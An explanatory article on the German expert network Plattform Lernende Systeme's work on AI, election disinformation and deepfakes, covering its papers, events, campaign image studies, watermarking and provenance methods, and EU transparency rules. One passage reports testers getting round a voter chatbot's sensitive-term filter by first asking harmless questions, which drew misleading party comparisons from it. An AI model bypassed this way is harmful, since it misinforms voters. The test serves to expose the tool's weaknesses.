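# Plattform Lernende Systeme on AI, Disinformation and Deepfakes

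## What PLS is and what it has done on disinformation since 2021

Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS, roughly "Learning Systems Platform") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence (AI). They come from universities, companies, trade unions and public bodies, and work in groups on subjects ranging from robotics to nursing care. Since 2021 some have also written and spoken about disinformation, meaning false or misleading information spread to deceive. Most of that work concerns elections. It covers how AI-made texts, voices and pictures could affect the way people form political opinions, and what lawmakers, journalists and schools might do about it.

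### Who runs PLS and whose views it publishes

Germany's federal research ministry founded PLS in 2017. The idea came from acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, and from the Hightech-Forum, a body that advised the government on research policy. The ministry funds the network, and acatech houses its office, which has staff in Munich and Berlin. Dorothee Bär, the minister for research, technology and space, and Claudia Eckert, acatech's president, chair the network together, according to its third progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025). They took over in 2025 from the former minister Bettina Stark-Watzinger and the outgoing acatech president Jan Wörner, as PLS announced at the time. A steering committee sets the network's direction. The ministry appointed all its members, who include managers from Bosch, SAP, Infineon and the translation company DeepL, as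 well as researchers.

The papers come from seven working groups, whose unpaid members discuss a subject and draft a white paper or a shorter discussion paper. The office coordinates the work, publishes the paper, and then turns its content into interviews, web pages and events for people who don't read white papers. The July 2024 paper on elections lists four professors as authors. Two members of the office staff edited it, and the office published it from acatech's Munich address.

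A PLS paper represents the views of the people who signed it, though a reader could mistake it for government policy because a minister chairs the network. In *KI im Superwahljahr 2024* ("AI in the super election year 2024"), Bieber, Heesen and colleagues (2024) expressly present their conclusions as their own assessment, and PLS describes itself as an "independent broker" between research, business and society. PLS is less careful about this distinction in its publicity. When the 2024 paper came out, PLS announced that its "experts" were calling for AI to be kept from influencing political processes, which sounds like a position of the whole network, although only four of its roughly 200 members had written the paper.

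Those four belong to a subgroup called Law and Ethics, one half of the working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics. Jessica Heesen, a philosopher and media ethicist at the University of Tübingen, leads the subgroup with Frauke Rostalski, who teaches criminal law and legal philosophy in Cologne. Christoph Bieber is a political scientist, formerly at Duisburg-Essen and now at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies. Armin Grunwald is a philosopher of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and in 2021 he also headed the office that assesses new technologies for the Bundestag, the German parliament. Tobias Matzner, professor of media, algorithms and society in Paderborn, and Alexander Roßnagel, a scholar of technology law in Kassel, also appear repeatedly in the subgroup's work on the subject.

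The mix of disciplines leans towards ethics and law. PLS's computer-security researchers belong to the sister subgroup, IT Security and Privacy. None of them signed the 2024 paper, but they do take part in the events.

### What counts as a deepfake, and how people make one

Misinformation is false information that, unlike disinformation, is not meant to deceive. Chatbots produce plenty of it. Bieber and colleagues reproduce an exchange of 12 April 2024 in which a user living in Germany, born on 8 May 2008, asked ChatGPT about voting in the European election that June. ChatGPT said the user could not vote because the minimum age was 18. Germany's minimum age was in fact 16, which the user would have reached a month before polling day. This unintended error could have kept someone from voting. Bieber and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation as a separate problem and discuss it mainly through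 deepfakes.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered and that passes for real. Use of the term varies slightly, even within PLS. Bieber and colleagues count generating images from a text description among the deepfake techniques. A year later, PLS wrote in its progress report that a wholly synthetic image is not in itself a deepfake, though people can use it like one. The wider definition is more practical, because a voter who believes a fake picture is equally deceived whether or not it was made from a real photograph.

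Some famous fakes were not deepfakes. In the summer of 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna took calls from a man they believed to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Later analysis found that the callers had probably not used generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Bieber and colleagues still include the case to show what a live deepfake could do.

PLS's list of techniques follows one from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Three of them alter faces in existing footage. Face swapping replaces one person's face with another's. As PLS explains it, a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) learns to reduce a face to a code for expression and lighting, then builds the other face from that code, so the new face has the same expression and lighting as the old one. Free apps offer this, and some models can do it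 almost in real time. Reenactment, also known as puppeteering, keeps the person's own face but changes its movements. Somebody performs in front of a camera, and the software transfers their head movements and expressions to the person in the video. Lip sync alters only the mouth, matching the lips to a new soundtrack so that the speaker appears to say words they never spoke.

There are two ways to forge a voice for the soundtrack. Text-to-speech software reads out whatever the forger types. Older systems stitched together recorded words and sounds, so they sounded robotic and could hardly express emotion. Newer ones build a model of a particular person's voice from recordings and apply it to any text. With voice conversion, the forger talks, and the software keeps the words but gives them the target's vocal characteristics. According to PLS, a few minutes of recordings are enough to train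 either kind. Voice conversion can run during a phone call, so it would suit an impostor like the false Klitschko.

The remaining technique, generation from text, needs no footage of the scene it shows. A user describes an image or a video and the software produces it. PLS explains two designs that can generate synthetic pictures:

- A generative adversarial network pairs two neural networks. One produces pictures, the other judges whether each picture comes from the training collection or is new, and the contest repeats until the judge can no longer tell.
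- A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have gradually buried in random noise. It learns to reverse the process, so that it can begin with pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left.

Photoshop and the first automatic image and video generators date from the 1990s, but making convincing audio and video used to require specialists. Bieber and colleagues argue that generative AI has improved the quality of fakes and increased the number of people who can make them.

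### Publications

PLS has published six main pieces that deal with the subject or touch on it:

- 2021: a white paper on AI and the individual voting decision, in which members of the working group asked how AI could support or distort the forming of opinions before an election.
- 2023: a white paper on AI in journalism.
- July 2024: *KI im Superwahljahr 2024*, which, as PLS notes, extends the 2021 paper, this time with generative AI at its centre.
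- 2024: a website, *KI und die demokratische Gesellschaft* ("AI and democratic society"), which PLS intends as a contribution to media literacy, the ability to judge sources and content.
- December 2025: a brochure on generative AI and its consequences for society, with authenticity and trust among its questions.
- 2026: a white paper on AI and children that asks for better protection, more education and clear rules.

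The tone shifted between the two election papers. PLS announced the first under the heading *More opportunities than threats* and saw the risk in campaigns and opinion-forming, because Germany does not use voting computers. The 2024 headline was about curbing possible manipulation early. ChatGPT had appeared in between, at the end of 2022, and the second paper cites the attention it drew as a reason both to look more closely and not to exaggerate.

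The work also tends to coincide with elections, though not reliably. The first paper preceded the Bundestag election of September 2021. The second came out in a year with a European election, several German state elections and a US presidential race. No new paper appeared for the early Bundestag election of February 2025. The 2025 progress report lists no publications after July 2024 on elections, although it does include an interview with Heesen on disinformation and two pages on deepfakes.

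### Events and what the speakers argued

The first public discussion took place online on 24 June 2021, three months before the Bundestag election, with science journalists as the audience. *AI and elections* (2021), Plattform Lernende Systeme's account of the discussion, shows that there was little alarm. Grunwald complained that people treat AI either as a cure-all or as a menace, and asked for a sober look at what it can do for elections. Bieber mostly discussed benefits, such as personalised information on parties and candidates. He also raised the less familiar problem of protecting the data that parties were collecting through campaign apps and analysing with machine learning.

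Matzner judged the risks so far to be relatively low, but he worried about how people would form opinions in the future. Social media recommend videos and news automatically, so manipulative content keeps reaching new audiences, and AI that analyses users' behaviour lets manipulators target them more precisely. He saw deepfakes as a growing risk.

Heesen argued that AI could be part of the remedy. Software might expose a deepfake by finding the material it was made from, and recommendation systems might deliberately show people views opposed to their own. Her detection method suits face swaps and lip-sync fakes, which start from an existing video. It helps much less against images generated from text, which may have no original to find, and this gap is larger now than it was in 2021.

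On 14 December 2023 acatech held its own online conference on disinformation, in which people from PLS had prominent roles. Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer who leads the IT Security and Privacy subgroup with Detlef Houdeau of Infineon, moderated. Christoph Neuberger, a communication scholar at the Freie Universität Berlin whom acatech (2023) described as a PLS member, gave the talk most relevant to the size of the problem.

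According to acatech's *Disinformation* (2023), Neuberger started from the premise that opinions now form largely on social media, where hardly anyone verifies a claim before publishing it. Empirical research, he reported, had found that misinformation does spread, but not very extensively, and that it reaches some groups far more than others, above all those whose world view it already fits. Researchers had found no general sign that fake news travels faster or has a wide impact. He also warned that corrections can backfire by repeating the falsehood. acatech's account does not name the studies behind these findings, so they are hard to check from it.

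Seven months later, Bieber and colleagues wrote that fake news spreads rapidly through social media. The two statements are compatible, since a rumour can spread quickly without spreading faster than accurate news. But someone who read only the 2024 paper would get a more worrying picture of how falsehoods spread than Neuberger's audience did. Neuberger, too, belongs to the Law and Ethics subgroup.

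Other speakers at the conference came from outside PLS. Lucia Reisch of Cambridge Judge Business School said that the tools for making deepfakes are cheap and widely available. Hanna Katharina Müller, who headed the interior ministry's division for hybrid threats and disinformation, said that "disinformation cannot simply be regulated out of existence". She thought that narratives that sow doubt were a harder problem than outright falsehoods, and wondered how the state could reach people who have turned away from it. Nicolas Müller of the Fraunhofer institute AISEC, a security research centre, discussed public education, automatic detection and signed certificates of origin, and concluded that none of them would be enough on its own.

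Several smaller events followed in 2024, an election year. In March the PLS office held a workshop in Berlin on telling fakes from facts. On 7 May acatech, PLS and the science-communication organisation Wissenschaft im Dialog held a public evening in Munich on AI, free opinion-forming and manipulation. acatech described the topic as AI's influence on which information people see on social media, and what this means for their opinions. PLS announced Neuberger and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a computer-security researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, among the speakers. Later that month Heesen, Bieber and Neuberger sat on a panel at re:publica, a Berlin festival on digital society, on whether free opinion-forming was in danger. In October Sadeghi discussed the technology and ethics of deepfakes at the government's digital summit in Frankfurt.

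Heesen gave her own view that spring in Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Demokratische Wahlen im KI-Zeitalter* (2024). She said that fair elections need good journalism, independent and varied media, and citizens who check information before they share it. Elections should not, in her view, depend on individual technologies. As in 2021, she expected AI to help identify false information, but she now put institutions and education first.

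By 2025 disinformation had become a lower priority for PLS. It held its conference *KI & WIR* ("AI and us") in Berlin on 30 September, with more than 200 guests. The programme in Brücklmeier (2025), *KI & WIR*, listed a discussion of how AI changes democratic societies and sessions on start-ups, technological sovereignty and the EU's AI Act, but did not list disinformation as a topic. PLS did not mention it when summing up the day's questions afterwards either.

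PLS was still publishing in May 2026. Its news page listed the work on children first, followed by papers on generative AI in companies and on municipal traffic. "Protection against misuse" is the closest to disinformation of the themes that PLS had announced for the coming years in its progress report.

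## How PLS assesses the risk to elections and public debate

Before a falsehood can affect an election, a person or program has to produce it, it has to spread, and people have to believe it. They may then vote differently, stay at home, or lose trust in the press and the election result. In 2021 PLS worried mostly about AI that spreads content, but by 2024 it was more worried about AI that produces it.

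### 2021: more opportunities than threats

Plattform Lernende Systeme summed up the 2021 white paper with the words "AI systems hardly pose a threat to elections". The paper itself is less relaxed. Heesen, Bieber and colleagues, in *KI-Systeme und die individuelle Wahlentscheidung* ("AI systems and the individual voting decision"), looked at how AI could manipulate opinions before a vote and described three routes:

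- **Distribution.** Search engines and social networks choose what people see by different criteria from a newspaper's. Automated accounts that pose as people can exploit this to give false stories more prominence. The authors called the risk of manipulation here high.
- **Personalised advertising.** Campaigns can combine personality profiles with behavioural research to push voters in a desired direction. The authors left open whether methods from product advertising work in politics.
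- **Deepfakes.** Many showed politically active people doing or saying things they never did. The authors put the pornographic share at 96%, with women as the main targets.

PLS weighed these risks against the prospect of better voting-advice apps, campaign organisation and election forecasts, but conceded that hardly anyone was using AI for these purposes yet. It was therefore comparing benefits that might come one day with risks that were already partly visible, which is a weak basis for saying that one outweighs the other.

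Bieber described the hoped-for benefits of AI in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wahlen*, an interview Plattform Lernende Systeme published in September 2021. He imagined a "digital twin", a program that would use its user's online habits and perhaps political preferences to pick out suitable election material. It could also deliberately broaden the user's view of the parties. He admitted that parties in Germany and elsewhere were still far from using learning systems. He also thought that people in online discussions needed to know whether they were talking to a human.

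By the Bundestag election of February 2025, voters could use AI tools that came closer to this idea. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes tests of one of them, WAHLWEISE. Its filter blocked questions containing sensitive terms, but the testers got past it for every blocked term by first asking something harmless about education and digitisation. When they asked which party best represented the values of a banned right-wing extremist group, the tool named the liberal FDP and explained that both the party and the group were liberal and cosmopolitan. A tool meant to inform voters had thus produced misinformation, though the testers were trying to break it, so their result gives no error rate for ordinary questions.

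In 2024, PLS still saw value in chatbots that answer questions about party programmes, provided that they are well regulated and use up-to-date information (Bieber et al.).

### The cases in the 2024 paper

Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls from an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November and falsely claimed that anyone who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election. Supporters who believed this would stay at home, even if their opinion of Biden had not changed. Campaigns can also use AI voices openly. "Ashley", an AI voice that called thousands of people on behalf of the US candidate Shamaine Daniels, began by saying that it was an AI.

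ChatGPT's wrong answer about the voting age could have had the same effect as the Biden calls, even though no one forged it. ChatGPT correctly calculated that the user would be at least 16, but then applied the outdated minimum age from earlier European elections.

Bieber and colleagues fear that voters will believe such answers without checking them. They point to automation bias, people's tendency to trust an algorithm more than another person's judgement. One exchange with GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, can't show how often this happens, but the paper also cites wider tests. Before the 2023 state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found invented poll figures in chatbot answers, and one bot consistently assigned the leading candidates in Hesse to the wrong parties. Bieber and colleagues give no error rates and no evidence that anyone missed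 a vote because of a chatbot.

The Slovak case is closer to what most people imagine an election deepfake to be. Two days before the September 2023 parliamentary election, somebody posted an audio recording on Facebook. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progresívne Slovensko, seemed to be discussing with the journalist Monika Tódová how to buy votes from the Roma minority. Both denied it at once, and the recording was found to be fake. But Slovak rules restrict statements by politicians and media just before a vote, so the correction was hard to spread. The timing may have mattered as much as the quality of the forgery. Bieber and colleagues do not say how many people heard the recording, believed it or voted differently because of it.

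Someone who can put a politician's face into a pornographic video can threaten to publish it unless she changes her position or leaves politics. Journalists can be blackmailed in the same way. The threat can work without any voter seeing the video. If it does, it affects who stands for office and what they dare to say, and a study of voters' reactions would miss that damage. PLS calls the risk to journalists realistic but describes no politician who gave in.

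Bieber and colleagues argue that there is too little data to show that AI affects election results. In their view, how falsehoods spread probably matters more than whether AI made them, and damage to trust is more likely than changed votes. They add that an attempt at manipulation is reason enough for protection.

### What researchers have measured since

In spring 2024, PLS knew of no substantial evidence beyond individual cases reported in the media, and it wrote that research would have to start with the 2024 elections. That was a fair description of the evidence it had. Such thin data can't show that AI is either harmful or harmless.

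Two groups of German researchers have since counted AI images in the campaign for the Bundestag election of 23 February 2025. *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026) covered a very large number of accounts. *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) focused on the main parties' own channels.

| | Kruschinski and Votta | Geise and colleagues |
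|---|---|---|
| Online services | Facebook and Instagram | Instagram |
| Accounts | More than 5,000 from 37 parties, including local branches and candidates | Major parties and their youth organisations |
| Period | Last four weeks | Last six weeks |
| Sample | 68,994 posts | 1,868 images |
| Made with AI | 945 posts (1.4%) | 68 images (3.6%, reported as 3.8%) |
| Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) | 7.0% of its posts | Around half of its images |

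The AfD, a far-right party, published 497 of the 945 AI posts in the larger sample. The other major parties used AI in about 0.4% of their posts, while two very small parties used it in more than half of theirs. The AfD's two figures probably differ so much because the larger sample includes its many local branches and candidates.

Both counts are uncertain, and the larger one is probably too low. Kruschinski and Votta first ran every image through Sightengine, a commercial detector, and had people check only those that scored at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their validation, this method missed about 18% of AI images. If the same rate held in the campaign, the true share would be about 1.7%. Geise and colleagues' coders first picked out suspicious images by eye and then ran them through the same detector, which scored half of them at 0.02 or less. If the coders were right, Kruschinski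 and Votta's filter would have discarded at least half of those images, and the real share could be well above 1.7%.

The images had little in common with the forged Biden calls or Slovak recording. About 70% of the AI posts in the larger study looked photorealistic, but they mostly showed anonymous citizens. Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor, appeared in 6%. In the smaller study, only four of the 68 images were portraits of a politician. Parties also published the images under their own names. Such images can still mislead, since a realistic picture of a crime that never happened looks like evidence of one, and none of the 68 carried a label.

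The German far right had started using generative AI earlier. In *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, identified 883 posts with AI-made content since April 2023. It named the AfD as a key source and saw AI as complementing established strategies by producing engaging material quickly and cheaply.

Neither campaign study measured whether anyone believed an image or changed their vote. Kruschinski and Votta came closest, finding that AI posts drew more likes, comments and shares than other posts, with no extra advantage for small parties. Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion, because people also comment on what annoys them. The AI may not have caused the extra engagement either, since the most common topic of the AI posts was immigration, which tends to provoke reactions however a party illustrates it. The studies do provide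 some of the information missing in 2024 by showing how much AI imagery German parties used and which parties used it, but they don't answer the question about voters that Bieber and colleagues left open.

### Does the spread matter more than the AI?

Bieber and colleagues suspect that social networks are a bigger problem for democracy than AI's role in disinformation, because fakes made without AI spread there just as fast. They qualify this with "presumably" and don't compare the two. Their suspicion is consistent with ISD's view that AI adds to existing methods, and with the case of the Klitschko impersonator who fooled three mayors, probably without generative AI.

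Not all of PLS's own cases depended on social networks. The Slovak recording did, but the Biden calls came by telephone, ChatGPT gave its answer to a single user, and a blackmailer may never publish anything. Measures aimed only at social networks would have missed the last three.

Production and spread are also hard to separate. The paper warns that AI can multiply convincing falsehoods almost without limit, and if that is right, the networks will have more to spread. The authors' suspicion is reasonable for a rumour that would have circulated anyway, but much weaker for chatbots and cloned voices, where AI both produces the falsehood and delivers it to one person at a time.

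### Trust and the liar's dividend

AI is expected to damage trust more than it changes votes because much disinformation aims to discredit elections and institutions in general. At the end of 2023, a fake video showed two presenters of *Tagesschau*, Germany's best-known television news programme, apologising for "brazen lies". The video didn't recommend a party, but viewers who believed it would have had less reason to trust the programme's reporting.

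The mechanism is plausible, but Bieber and colleagues present no measurements of trust, so their claim is best read as an informed guess. They doubt an effect on votes because the data are missing, yet they expect an effect on trust without data for that either. They may well be right about trust. Trust in the media changes slowly and for many reasons, so AI's contribution would be hard to isolate even if it were large.

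They support it with the "liar's dividend", a term they use loosely to mean that people who create false information always profit, if only because uncertainty and distrust of public communication grow. The usual meaning is narrower. Kruschinski and Votta, following the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, use the term for cases where politicians dismiss a genuine photo or video as AI-made, which becomes easier once the public knows that any image could be fake.

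PLS's members knew this meaning. The 2021 paper had already described people who dismiss incriminating recordings as deepfakes, though its short version doesn't use the term. Heesen explained it correctly to PLS in May 2024, two months before the 2024 paper appeared. She did so again in *AI and democratic elections* (2024), PLS's announcement of the paper, saying that populists could call true reporting a deepfake.

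Removing and correcting fakes helps when forgers are the ones who benefit, but it does nothing when a politician benefits by dismissing a real recording as fake. In that case, journalists need a way to prove that the recording is genuine. Warnings about deepfakes, including PLS's own, can make this problem worse, because the more often experts tell the public that it can't trust its eyes, the easier it becomes to deny a real video.

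### Is the attempt enough?

Bieber and colleagues argue that a democracy must protect its procedures even if nobody can show that any seat changed hands. This is a claim about what democracies owe their voters, so no study could refute it. States apply the same principle when they punish attempted fraud whether or not it succeeds.

But the argument doesn't settle how much protection is justified. A notice on an AI-made video is a small burden. The authors also propose blocking accounts that spread political falsehoods on a significant scale, or limiting their reach, and they acknowledge that such interference with free speech always needs a justification. The size of the harm matters for such measures, and the authors could not establish that harm. The argument also doesn't cover ChatGPT's mistake about the voting age, because nobody was trying to mislead voters, so the case for protecting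 them from chatbot errors has to rest on the damage those errors do.

The paper warns that anyone who stresses manipulation too much may underestimate voters' ability to cope with new technology and slip into "digital paternalism". Neuberger supported this view at the acatech conference, where he reported that misinformation mostly reaches people whose world view it already fits. Yet the paper also says that generative AI makes voters more susceptible to errors, and PLS promoted the paper with a call to keep AI from influencing political processes. The paper doesn't say which measures would go too far, but it also rejects the opposite mistake of leaving citizens to defend democratic debate by themselves.

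### The 2025 brochure

Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunft gestalten! Mit generativer KI* ("Shaping the future with generative AI") covers work, energy use and corporate power as well as disinformation. Of the thirteen members who advised on it, only Heesen had also signed the 2024 paper. The preface calls the authenticity of content a central issue and warns that convincing forgeries challenge the credibility of the media, undermine trust in institutions and ultimately endanger democracy.

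The brochure omits the 2024 paper's caveat that nobody had shown an effect on elections. It deliberately describes conflicts of interest instead of estimating how likely different futures are, because such estimates are mostly speculative. That makes sense for visions of life with AI assistants but is less convincing for elections, where researchers can count posts and test chatbots. The brochure's election example is still the wrong answers that chatbots gave two years earlier, before the 2023 votes in Bavaria and Hesse.

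It is more precise about trust than the 2024 paper. It distinguishes people who can't tell whether something is fake from people who begin to doubt information that may be true, and warns that such doubts can weaken confidence in science and journalism. It traces these doubts to the deliberate placing of forged content and to the possibility that people form their opinions less in public and more in private conversations with chatbots. The second cause is new in PLS's work on elections.

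The 2024 paper argued that election advertising should be public so that others can contradict and correct it. It made this argument about microtargeting, the practice of showing different political advertisements to different groups. A private chat leaves even less chance of correction, because no opponent or journalist sees what the chatbot told the voter. Counts of public posts, like those from the 2025 campaign, can't capture these conversations either.

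## Marking content at its source, and the EU rules that require it

Forged recordings would do less harm if people could check where a file came from. Bieber and colleagues discuss two technical aids, provenance records and watermarks. A provenance record is a signed statement of a file's origin and later changes, and a watermark is a signal inside AI output that marks it as AI-made. When they wrote, using these methods was voluntary for companies in the EU. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark what their AI systems produce and many users to label deepfakes.

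### How a provenance record works

Digital signatures rely on a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. A broadcaster that wants to sign a video proceeds as follows:

1. Its software computes a hash of the video, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. The software writes a statement containing the hash, the date, the broadcaster's name and perhaps the edits so far.
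3. It uses the private key to compute a signature for this statement. It attaches both to the file, along with a certificate in which a trusted body confirms that the public key belongs to the broadcaster.

The viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the statement. If someone has changed the video since it was signed, the hashes differ. The software then uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. Editing programs that support the system can add a signed statement for each change, so the record becomes a history of the file.

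A valid record proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A missing record proves almost nothing, since taking a screenshot is enough to lose it. The system also needs certificate issuers and software that everyone accepts, and Bieber and colleagues point out that someone has to build this infrastructure first.

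### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. An image generator can use a secret key to produce a pattern of brightness changes too faint to see and spread it over the whole picture. A detector with the same key measures how closely a picture matches the pattern. Unmarked pictures match only by chance, so the detector reports a watermark when the match exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but flags more genuine photographs.

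With text, the developer has to influence the choice of words. A language model picks each word from a range of likely candidates. In one method, the key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "favoured" at that point, and the model leans slightly towards that half. The detector counts the favoured words. If *k* of *n* words are favoured, it computes

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2),

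which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured ones, give or take 7. If the detector finds 130, z is about 4.2, and the odds of that happening by chance are well below one in 10,000. A single sentence is too short for this test, and rephrasing a longer text weakens the mark.

Bieber and colleagues say that watermarks must be impossible to forge or delete and must work across online services, and that companies must share them with outside fact-checkers. If a forger can delete the mark, they can pass off a fake as real. They could also discredit a genuine photograph by adding the mark to it, which is a technical way to gain the liar's dividend. And if every company's mark needs its own detector, fact-checkers have to try the detectors one after another.

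The conditions are hard to meet together, because wider access to a detector makes it easier for a forger to keep altering a fake until the detector misses it. EU law requires less. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. "Robust" includes resistance to deliberate attacks, but companies don't have to use methods that don't exist yet.

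### Who would have to show origin?

In their summary, Bieber and colleagues recommend a *Herkunftspflicht*, a duty to show where content comes from, to curb manipulation. Later in the paper, but not in the summary, they concede that hostile actors will naturally avoid provenance records. The records can therefore confirm reliable content but are much less useful for exposing deliberate falsehoods.

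The effect of a duty to mark content depends on who has it, which the paper doesn't specify. If it falls on people who publish content, only the honest will comply. If it falls on companies that make AI generators, forgers' output will be marked too, because the software adds the mark automatically. A forger then has to remove the mark or find a generator that doesn't add one. Some will manage that, but it takes more effort than not signing.

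Provenance records are more convincing as protection for genuine recordings. A journalist with a signed video can answer a politician who calls it a deepfake. If *Tagesschau* had signed all its broadcasts, viewers who knew to look for a signature could have noticed that the fake apology by its presenters lacked one. But once people expect signatures, they may disbelieve a witness who filmed something real on an old phone.

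In its 2025 brochure, Plattform Lernende Systeme puts more weight on labels. It wants people to label everything they make with generative AI, and says that AI-made journalism should also be transparent and verifiable. It expects a label even on a harmless deepfake of John F. Kennedy that researchers in Darmstadt made for teaching. A separate "KI-Decision-Inside" label would identify applications that make decisions with some autonomy, so that people notice where AI already plays a part. The brochure refers to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, for the legal requirements, but the brochure's demand that AI content should "always" carry a label goes well beyond that law.

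### The three duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out four transparency duties. One covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features, and has little to do with disinformation. The three that are relevant here distinguish between providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one for professional purposes.

| What it covers | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
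|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, voice bots and AI agents | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark and offer a way to detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deepfakes and some texts on public affairs | Deployer | Add a label that people can see or hear | 2 August 2026 |

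Chatbot users must be told, no later than the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Notices that aren't enough include a line in the terms and conditions and vague words such as "assistant", according to *Fit & proper AI* (Schreiber and Steyer, 2026), a presentation from Austria's media and telecoms regulator based on the draft guidelines.

This disclosure duty covers any AI system meant to deal directly with people, including a bot that a party uses only for canvassing. The European Commission notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to the underlying models. The 2024 paper is slightly wrong on this duty, because it ties it to general-purpose models and cites it in one place as Article 52, its number in the draft law, and in another as Article 50. "Ashley", the US campaign voice that introduced itself as an AI, would have complied. Germans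 are unlikely to get a similar call, since advertising calls in Germany need prior consent. Disclosure also doesn't make a chatbot's answers correct, and the user who asked ChatGPT about the voting age already knew it was a chatbot.

**Machine-readable marks.** Besides marking content, providers must give people a tool that reads the mark and shows the result in an understandable form. The European Commission would like such tools to run on people's own devices, and accepts a provider's own detector only until common standards exist. Providers may use provenance records but don't have to keep a file's full history.

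This helps someone who has a file and doubts it. It would have done little for voters who answered the phone and heard the cloned voice of President Biden, because they had no file to test. The European Commission treats the information as due when a person decides to check.

The rules also leave a gap for open-source software. Complete open-source AI systems must mark their output, but developers who release only a component, such as a model, do not have to. The European Commission only encourages them to build marking in. A forger with some technical skill could download such a model and run it without a watermark.

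**Visible labels.** Deployers must label deepfakes in a way people can notice without any tool, so the hidden mark is not enough. The legal definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video made or altered by AI that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission counts things that could plausibly exist as "existing", and it doesn't matter whether the maker meant to deceive. This is closer to the wide definition in the 2024 paper than to the narrower one in PLS's progress report. Under it, many of the unlabelled party images of 2025 that show photorealistic citizens would probably need a label today.

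Private individuals are exempt from the labelling duty, including, in the European Commission's examples, people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A party's press office would have to label a fake video of an opponent, but not a supporter who made the same video at home. This is a large gap for rumours before an election, since much of the material that circulates online comes from private accounts. Deutscher Bundestag's *Transparenzpflichten bei der Nutzung KI-generierter bildlicher Darstellungen in Werbekampagnen* (2024), a research paper on AI images in advertising, had already pointed out that the law leaves out purely private use. Online services that only distribute other people's content also have no labelling duty under Article 50.

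Published AI-written texts on matters of public interest also need a label, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review has to include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. A chatbot's news summary that only one user sees is not a published text and needs no such label, so this part of the law largely doesn't cover the private conversations that worried PLS in 2025.

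The German government describes the exception for journalism too broadly. It announced in *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* (2026) that journalistic work needs no label if an editorial team checks it and takes responsibility for it. The European Commission applies this exception only to text. It lists a newspaper podcast with cloned presenters' voices as a deepfake, which must be labelled even if an editor approves it.

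### The fake Scholz video

The activist group Zentrum für Politische Schönheit ("Centre for Political Beauty") made a video in which Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, seemed to announce proceedings to ban the AfD. Bieber and colleagues think the group probably meant it as satire, but on 13 February 2024 the Landgericht Berlin II, a regional court, issued an interim order forbidding the group to distribute it. The court held that the video caused confusion about who was behind it and so infringed the right to a name in German civil law.

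Article 50 did not yet apply when the group released the video. If the group released it today, the company behind the software would have to put a machine-readable mark in the video, even if it was satire. The group would probably count as a deployer, because the private exemption covers only individuals acting for purely personal reasons. The video shows a real politician taking a step he could plausibly have taken, and if viewers could believe it, it is a deepfake regardless of what the group intended.

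Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a label, but it may take a form that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly and looks at the style, the setting and what the audience expects. A picture that clearly mocks a politician's decisions qualifies for this lighter rule. A sober announcement about a ban that Germans really were debating is a harder case, and if viewers can't tell that it is satire, the full labelling duty applies.

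The disclosure requirement is awkward for satire that works by briefly fooling people. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), companies and organisations that sign the EU's code of practice promise to disclose such deepfakes without hampering enjoyment of the work. But people must still be told when they first see the content, and an opening notice would give the joke away.

Even a perfect label would not make the video lawful, because the lighter duty does not change other people's rights. A clear label might still have weakened the case against the group, because the court objected to confusion, which such a label reduces.

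### The code of practice, the guidelines and enforcement

The voluntary code of practice of June 2026 turns the general duties into instructions. As Schreiber and Steyer summarise it, providers should combine electronic signatures and timestamps with an invisible watermark, and detection should normally be free. The visible label should contain the letters "AI". Audio should begin with a short notice, and long videos should repeat the label, such as after advertising breaks. Combining signatures with a watermark makes sense because signatures can carry detailed information but are easy to lose, and a watermark is harder to remove, though it carries little information.

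According to the European Commission, providers who follow the code can use it to show that they comply. Those who don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They also came late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. By November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered versions in German and most other EU languages and described the text as adopted.

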